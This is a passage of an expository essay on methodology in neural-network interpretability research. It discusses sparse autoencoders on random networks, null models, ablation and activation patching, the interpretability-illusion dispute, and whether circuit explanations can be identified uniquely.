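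| Network | Description score, layers 0–8 | Description score, layers 12–28 | Spread over words, layers 0–8 | Spread over words, layers 12–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Before training | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Each average covers only six or ten features, so small differences in the table mean little. But the last column fits what Heap and colleagues found across all their features. In later layers, the trained network's features respond to a variety of words, while those of random networks still respond to only one or two. One feature in layer 28 of the untrained network was active on the letters "old" and scored 0.97 because such a feature is easy to describe. A feature that responds to a broader idea is harder to describe and may score lower, even though researchers would find it more interesting. Only the trained network had features that were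 both active on many words and well described.

In an early version of the paper, Heap and colleagues took their results to suggest that autoencoders offer limited insight into what a network has learned. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of that version, one researcher objected that the scores were similar because random networks still have single-word features, which are the easiest kind for a language model to describe. Another blamed how researchers evaluate autoencoders and was willing to bet that the features of random networks are much worse.

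Participants also pointed out that Anthropic had tried a random network in 2023, in its first paper on sparse autoencoders. Its researchers found many features for single words, such as "file" and "nature", and others that were active on a seemingly arbitrary mix of recognisable text, such as computer code. They couldn't find sensible interpretations for the second kind, and concluded that training gives a network's activations a richer structure than the words in the data alone would. This is a useful counterexample, although it depends on the judgement of people who seem to have known which features came from the random network. Someone could repeat the comparison as a lineup, with readers who don't know which network each feature came from.

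Heap and colleagues concede much of this in the current version of the paper. They now claim only that a high average description score is not enough to prove that autoencoders learn meaningful features from trained networks, not that autoencoders fail to learn them. This narrower claim is well supported. A researcher who reports that her features are easy to describe has not yet shown that the network learned them, but she could do so by comparing their complexity with that of features from a random network.

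It is still puzzling that random networks have features that make any sense. Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text. Suppose each activation x is a mixture of a few active causes, z, out of a long list:

x = Dz + noise

If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

If the input is a mixture of a few causes, multiplying it by random weights gives a mixture of the same causes in different proportions, so an autoencoder may still be able to separate them. The layers of a real network do more than multiply, but in a small simulation the structure survived those other operations too. In another simulation, a random network made even featureless noise look like a mixture of a few causes, which suggests that random networks can also create some of the structure. Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks preserve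 structure in the input and some that they create it, and did not decide between the two explanations.

### Autoencoders with random parts

A researcher can also keep the trained language model and randomise the tool she uses to study it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2-2B and another language model. In one version they fixed the encoder at random values, and in another they fixed the decoder, which assigns each feature a direction in the model's activations. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move only while its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

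Korznikov and colleagues report that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders on the standard measures. This is mostly true of the soft-frozen version. For one type of autoencoder, the soft-frozen version had a description score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version, and did at least as well when the researchers used features to edit facts the model had learned. For another type, the soft-frozen version explained 79 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 percent for the fully trained version.

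But a soft-frozen direction can still learn a great deal. If r is the random starting direction, it can move as far as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. Its similarity to u is then 0.6. In Gemma-2-2B, a direction consists of 2,304 numbers, and two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 in size. The soft-frozen autoencoder can therefore line up with a concept about 30 times more closely than a random direction typically would. Its encoder is also free to learn when each feature should be active, and that is what the description score measures. A tie with this baseline may mean only that autoencoders don't need much freedom to learn.

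The versions with a fully random part are better null models, and they did worse on most measures. They explained about 60 percent of the variation. On the editing task, they scored between 0.57 and 0.63, compared with about 0.73 for full training. When the encoder was random, only about 30 percent of features had a description score above 0.7.

The exception was a task in which researchers choose the one feature that best tracks a known concept, such as sentiment, and use it to classify new examples. A random decoder scored 0.70, the same as full training, and a random encoder scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.5. With more than 73,000 features to choose from, some random direction will detect almost any broad concept passably well. Even if the sentiment researcher's best feature also works on new reviews, a random set of features of the same size might have produced one nearly as good.

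These comparisons test for false positives. To find out what autoencoders miss, Korznikov and colleagues also tested them on artificial activations made from 3,200 directions the researchers had chosen, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were active far more often than others, as seems to happen in real networks, four types of autoencoder all explained about 71 percent of the variation. Yet three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all among the most often active, and the best found 43 percent. An autoencoder can thus reproduce activations fairly well using the wrong directions. Real activations may behave differently, because the artificial directions were active independently of one another.

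### Null models that are too easy or too hard to beat

A null model is too easy to beat if it lacks more than the structure under study. Heap and colleagues' version with fresh random numbers for every word shows that their scoring method can return a low score. But if an autoencoder beats that version, the result shows only that the activations are related to the text.

Shuffling can also remove too much structure. Suppose the sentiment researcher has 1,000 reviews of 50 films. Reviews of the same film mostly agree, and they share its title and its actors' names. A feature that responds to an actor's name may therefore be higher on favourable reviews just because that actor's two films happened to be good. If she shuffles the labels of individual reviews, she breaks up the groups of reviews that share a label. Accidental links like this one will then be weaker in the shuffled data than in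 the real data, so the feature will look significant. She should instead shuffle whole films, keeping the labels within each film together, which is simplest when every film has the same number of reviews.

Researchers who compare a trained network with one that has random weights must also decide how much of the trained network to preserve. Heap and colleagues found that, on several measures, a trained network was more similar to networks with random weights of the same average and variance than to itself before training. A difference between a trained network and its starting point might therefore come partly from the size of the weights rather than from anything the network learned to compute.

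Researchers may discard a real finding if the null model they compare it with is too hard to beat. A null model is too hard to beat if it still contains the structure it is supposed to lack, or if it has an advantage unrelated to the question. The soft-frozen autoencoder, for example, keeps much of that structure. Mahale's large random circuits looked more consistent than the ones his software had found until he compared circuits of equal size.

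Whether a null model is fair also depends on the claim being tested. The random networks in the part-of-speech test are a good comparison for the claim that BERT's layers compute parts of speech, but they are too strict for the weaker claim that the activations only contain part-of-speech information. Shuffled labels would be enough to test the weaker claim.

Because many null models are available, a researcher can also choose among them after seeing the results. If she tries five and reports only the one she rejects, her p-value is no longer valid. She can avoid this by naming the null model and the claim it tests in advance, or by reporting all five.

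## Testing explanations by intervention

A probe for sentiment doesn't show whether a network's later layers use the sentiment information it detects to produce the output. This is true even if the probe's result remains significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, holds on new reviews from several sources and is far better than the results of probes on networks with random weights. To find out whether the later layers use the information, the sentiment researcher has to change the activations and see how the output responds.

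### Readable and used information

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It takes in a number x, calculates three hidden values and combines them into an output y:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = (0 × h₁) + (2 × h₂) + (1 × h₃)

The network's output always equals x. A probe can decode x perfectly from either h₁ or h₃, however much new data the researcher collects. But the network multiplies h₁ by zero, so x reaches the output only through h₃. The remaining value, h₂, is always zero, so a probe can't decode anything from it, but raising h₂ would change the output.

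Large networks also contain information they don't use. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues, which showed that probes can detect properties that come from a network's word embeddings and that the network does not use for its task. They also cite 2026 studies of models that reason in internal activations instead of written words. Researchers had proposed explanations of how these "latent thoughts" shape a model's answers, but the thoughts often turned out not to cause the answers.

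### Ablation

An ablation tests the claim that a network needs a component for some behaviour:

1. Run the network on a set of inputs and record its outputs.
2. Run it again on the same inputs, replacing the component's activation with another value.
3. Compare the outputs. If the claim is right, the behaviour should get worse or disappear.

In the small network, replacing h₁ with zero does not change the output, while replacing h₃ with zero makes every output zero. Ablation therefore reveals a difference between these two values that the probe could not detect.

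The result of an ablation may depend on the value that replaces the component's activation. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) describes two common choices, which are zero and the component's activation on a slightly altered input. For example, a language model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. Changing 1973 to 1901 removes that restriction but leaves the rest of the sentence the same. Using zero removes everything the component contributes, and because the component's activation may never normally be zero, the model may fail only because the value is unfamiliar.

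A component may matter even if ablating it changes nothing. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated an important part of a language model, other parts sometimes compensated, which they called the "hydra effect".

### Activation patching

With activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run into another. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a model that knows where famous landmarks are:

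1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite that component's activation with the stored one.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

The answer should become "Paris" if the component passes the landmark's city to later layers, but also if it only identifies the landmark and later layers look up the city. To distinguish these hypotheses with a second patch, the researcher could run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is made of" and copy the component's activation into a run on "The Colosseum is made of". The answer should become "iron" if the component identifies the landmark, and stay the same if it carries only the city.

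Researchers can test a whole proposed algorithm this way. They swap activations between many pairs of inputs, make the corresponding swaps in the algorithm, and check whether the model and the algorithm give the same output. The fraction of swaps for which the outputs match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

### Two pathways to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small example of a network with a built-in backup. The input X is 0 or 1, two components each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1:

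A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

Setting only component A or only component B to zero doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. A researcher who ablated the components one at a time might conclude that the network uses neither, although ablating both always makes the output 0.

Researchers looking for a circuit usually ask which components are enough by themselves to produce the behavior being studied. To test a proposed circuit, they keep it and ablate everything else. The table compares the network's output with what each possible circuit predicts.

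| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither component | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary inputs in the first two columns rule out only the empty circuit. The other three circuits fit perfectly, and more ordinary inputs would not separate them. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between {A} and {B}, which no reasonable preference can break because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

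Setting the components directly does distinguish between the circuits. When X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but {B} predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, which leaves {A, B} as the only circuit that predicts every result.

In the original ablations, the network still outputs 1 when X is 1 and the researcher sets A to 0, whereas the explanation {A} predicts 0. The result that made A look irrelevant is therefore evidence against the claim that A alone produces the output.

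### Identifiability

To define identifiability, Méloux and colleagues first specify what they call an interpretability task. It consists of the questions an explanation should answer, the explanations a researcher is willing to consider, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over the questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the smallest error L, ignoring differences the researcher has decided don't matter. If she asks only about ordinary inputs, L is zero for {A}, {B} and {A, B}, so the task is not identifiable. It becomes identifiable if she also asks what happens when she sets A or B, because then L is zero only for {A, B}.

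Whether the task is identifiable for a given network thus depends on the questions asked. As long as some explanation on the list is exactly right, adding questions can only reduce the number that fit perfectly. When several still fit, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all of them. If the network is tested only on ordinary inputs, the correct conclusion is that either pathway is sufficient.

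The example is easy because the researcher knows where both pathways are. In a large network, a backup pathway may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions would reveal it.

### How many explanations fit a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that fit neural networks small enough to search thoroughly. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, then looked for explanations in two ways.

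First, they tried every possible circuit and kept those that always gave the right output. For each one, they looked for logical operations, such as "and" and "or", that its neurons could be performing. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

Second, they started with two algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. Both algorithms met the required interchange intervention accuracy of 1, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network. Swapping activations identifies the right circuit in the two-pathway example, but here it did not narrow the candidates to one algorithm.

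They repeated the experiment with networks of different sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These medians exclude networks where they found no explanation. No network had exactly one explanation under the first approach, and fewer than 2 percent did under the second. The counts for the first approach are too low because the researchers considered only circuits that left out a substantial part of the network.

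But the explanations disagree less than the counts suggest. In another three-neuron network that Méloux and colleagues describe, one algorithm checks that "at least one input is 1" and "not both are 1" are true. Another checks that "neither is 1" and "both are 1" are false. The two can use the same pair of neurons, with the meanings of high and low activation reversed. Most people would call this one explanation worded two ways. However, the explanations can really disagree about where the network computes "at least one input is 1", because either of two neurons could represent it.

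It is also unclear how far the result extends to large models. Training a small network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, and language models do far more than four. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 perfect circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these. Mahale's many analyses of GPT-2 small, a real language model, also produced conflicting circuits, although many of them performed badly.

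### The subspace patching dispute

A feature is often a direction in a component's activations, so researchers may want to patch only that direction. If a is the stored activation, b is the current one and v is a direction of length 1, the new activation is

b + (v·a − v·b)v

Patching along a direction v replaces the amount of v in activation b with the amount in activation a and leaves the rest of b unchanged. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can produce the expected change in output even when the network does not normally use that direction.

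In their three-value network, suppose the current input is 1 and the stored run had an input of 5. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The researcher patches along an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂, which is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is

(0 × 3) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 5

The output is exactly what the network would produce for an input of 5, even though h₁ never affects the output and h₂ is zero for every input. The patch used the difference between the two values of h₁ to make h₂ nonzero. The researcher might therefore conclude, mistakenly, that this direction carries the input. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

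They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the two-name task with Mary and John that Mahale later used. They searched for a direction that the model uses to represent which name came first, choosing the one that most changed the model's prediction when patched. Previous work had found that an MLP layer, one of the model's processing blocks, contributed little to this task. They compared this layer with the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

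| What they patched | Fall in the log-odds of the correct name | Predictions that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| The best direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction, minus the part that cannot affect the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

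Patching the whole MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, but patching one direction in it had a large effect the other way. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, just as h₁ could not affect the small network's output. Makelov and colleagues think it is unlikely that the layer really contains two signals that normally cancel out, because their results suggest that many layers would have to contain such pairs.

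Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the search method, objected to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as reflecting how networks really spread information across neurons. They argue that removing the ineffective part of a direction is a bad test because even h₃ fails it. By their calculation, patching along what remains of h₃ raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

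That calculation leaves the remaining part shorter than length 1, which the patching formula does not allow. With the correct length, the output reaches 5 and h₃ passes. The correction therefore improves the result, although Wu and colleagues say it would make it worse. The mixture of h₁ and h₂ also passes with this length, because only one direction affects this network's output. The test therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the misleading one here, but it may in a larger layer.

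Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the small network. If a researcher describes the hidden values using different axes, the misleading direction can play the role that h₃ played. In GPT-2, the new axes would have to combine activations from different components, so the objection is weaker against their main result.

Wu and colleagues also count a direction that changes only 4 percent of predictions as a failure to find anything. They point out that a drop in the model's confidence from 50.5 to 50.25 percent would roughly halve the log-odds. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but GPT-2 starts out much more confident than that. Its average odds are about 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and a 46.7 percent fall in the log-odds reduces them to roughly 6 to 1. Several components with effects this large could together change the answer.

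The two teams mostly agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the best direction changed about 4 percent of predictions in the MLP layer and 70 percent in the residual stream. The teams disagree about what a successful patch shows. The misleading direction lets a researcher control the output of the small network, but it poorly describes how the network normally works, because the patch sets h₂ to 2, a value that no input produces.

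Later work suggests that the problem goes beyond single directions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study by Denis Sutter and colleagues, who found that methods for matching algorithms to activations can produce explanations even for networks with random weights. A search for the direction or mapping with the largest effect needs a null model and held-out examples, as a search for correlations does. Wu and colleagues make a related criticism of another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, which fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

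### Tests for circuits

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour may still include useless parts or leave out a backup. Shi and colleagues propose three criteria for an ideal circuit and a statistical test for each:

- The circuit should do the task as well as the full model. On random examples, each should outperform the other about equally often.
- Removing the circuit should remove the ability. The performance of what is left should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
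- The circuit should have no unnecessary connections. The researchers add random connections, measure how much the score changes when they remove one, and check whether removing a connection from the original circuit matters more than that.

Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. The two built into networks by hand passed all three tests. Of the four discovered in trained models, one for repeating earlier text passed the second and third tests, and one for completing code documentation passed only the third. The circuits for the two-name task and for the years of a war passed none. Even so, Shi and colleagues say the discovered circuits are far from random parts of the model.

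The null hypothesis in all three tests is that the circuit is ideal. Passing therefore means only that no clear flaw was found, and a circuit is more likely to pass when it is tested on fewer examples.

Redundancy also makes the criteria conflict. In the two-pathway network, the circuit {A} violates the second criterion because B can still do the task after the researcher removes A. {A, B} violates the third because removing either component alone doesn't change the output. No circuit satisfies all three criteria, even though the network is simple and {A, B} describes it completely.

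The 2024 tests evaluate one circuit at a time, so they cannot show whether a different circuit would do equally well. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues call these tests the closest existing version of what they recommend. The researchers extend the approach to other kinds of explanation and ask others to check whether the evidence fits only one explanation.

### What counts as a good explanation

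Researchers disagree about whether they need a unique explanation. Realists think a network runs one particular algorithm and that their job is to discover it. The two-pathway network supports this view, because {A} and {B} are wrong about how it works even though both predict every ordinary output. Researchers can also record and change any number in a network, which gives them a better chance of discovering its algorithm than biologists have with a brain.

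But realists need evidence that singles out one algorithm, and current tests often don't provide it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter rules, such as requiring researchers to account for every part of the network and justify leaving any part out of an explanation. Even then, more than one explanation may sometimes remain, as in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

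Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control a network. If two explanations lead to the same answers to every question a researcher cares about, she can use either. She can also measure how well an explanation helps with prediction and control without first settling what the "true" algorithm is.

An explanation that answers a pragmatist's current questions may not answer her later ones. The circuits {A} and {B} predict ordinary outputs equally well, but a developer who relied on {A} and removed A would not stop the behaviour. A pragmatist therefore has to say in advance what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues, who favour pragmatism, add that a result that looks useful still needs a null model and a measure of uncertainty.

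Other researchers choose the simplest explanation that fits. Some preference of this kind is unavoidable, as Goodman showed with his riddle, and simple explanations are easier to use because people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts. But in the two-pathway network, {A} and {B} are each simpler than {A, B}, so researchers who follow this rule would reject the only circuit that predicts the results of the interventions. The rule works better for choosing among explanations that have already passed intervention tests.

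The evidence the sentiment researcher needs depends on her claim. To make a model write more favourable reviews, she needs only a direction that reliably does this on new prompts, whichever pathway it acts through. To claim that the model normally relies on her feature to judge reviews, she should also check that the feature affects the output at values it has on real reviews. She should then look for an intervention for which a rival explanation predicts a different result. If she can't find one, she should report both explanations.
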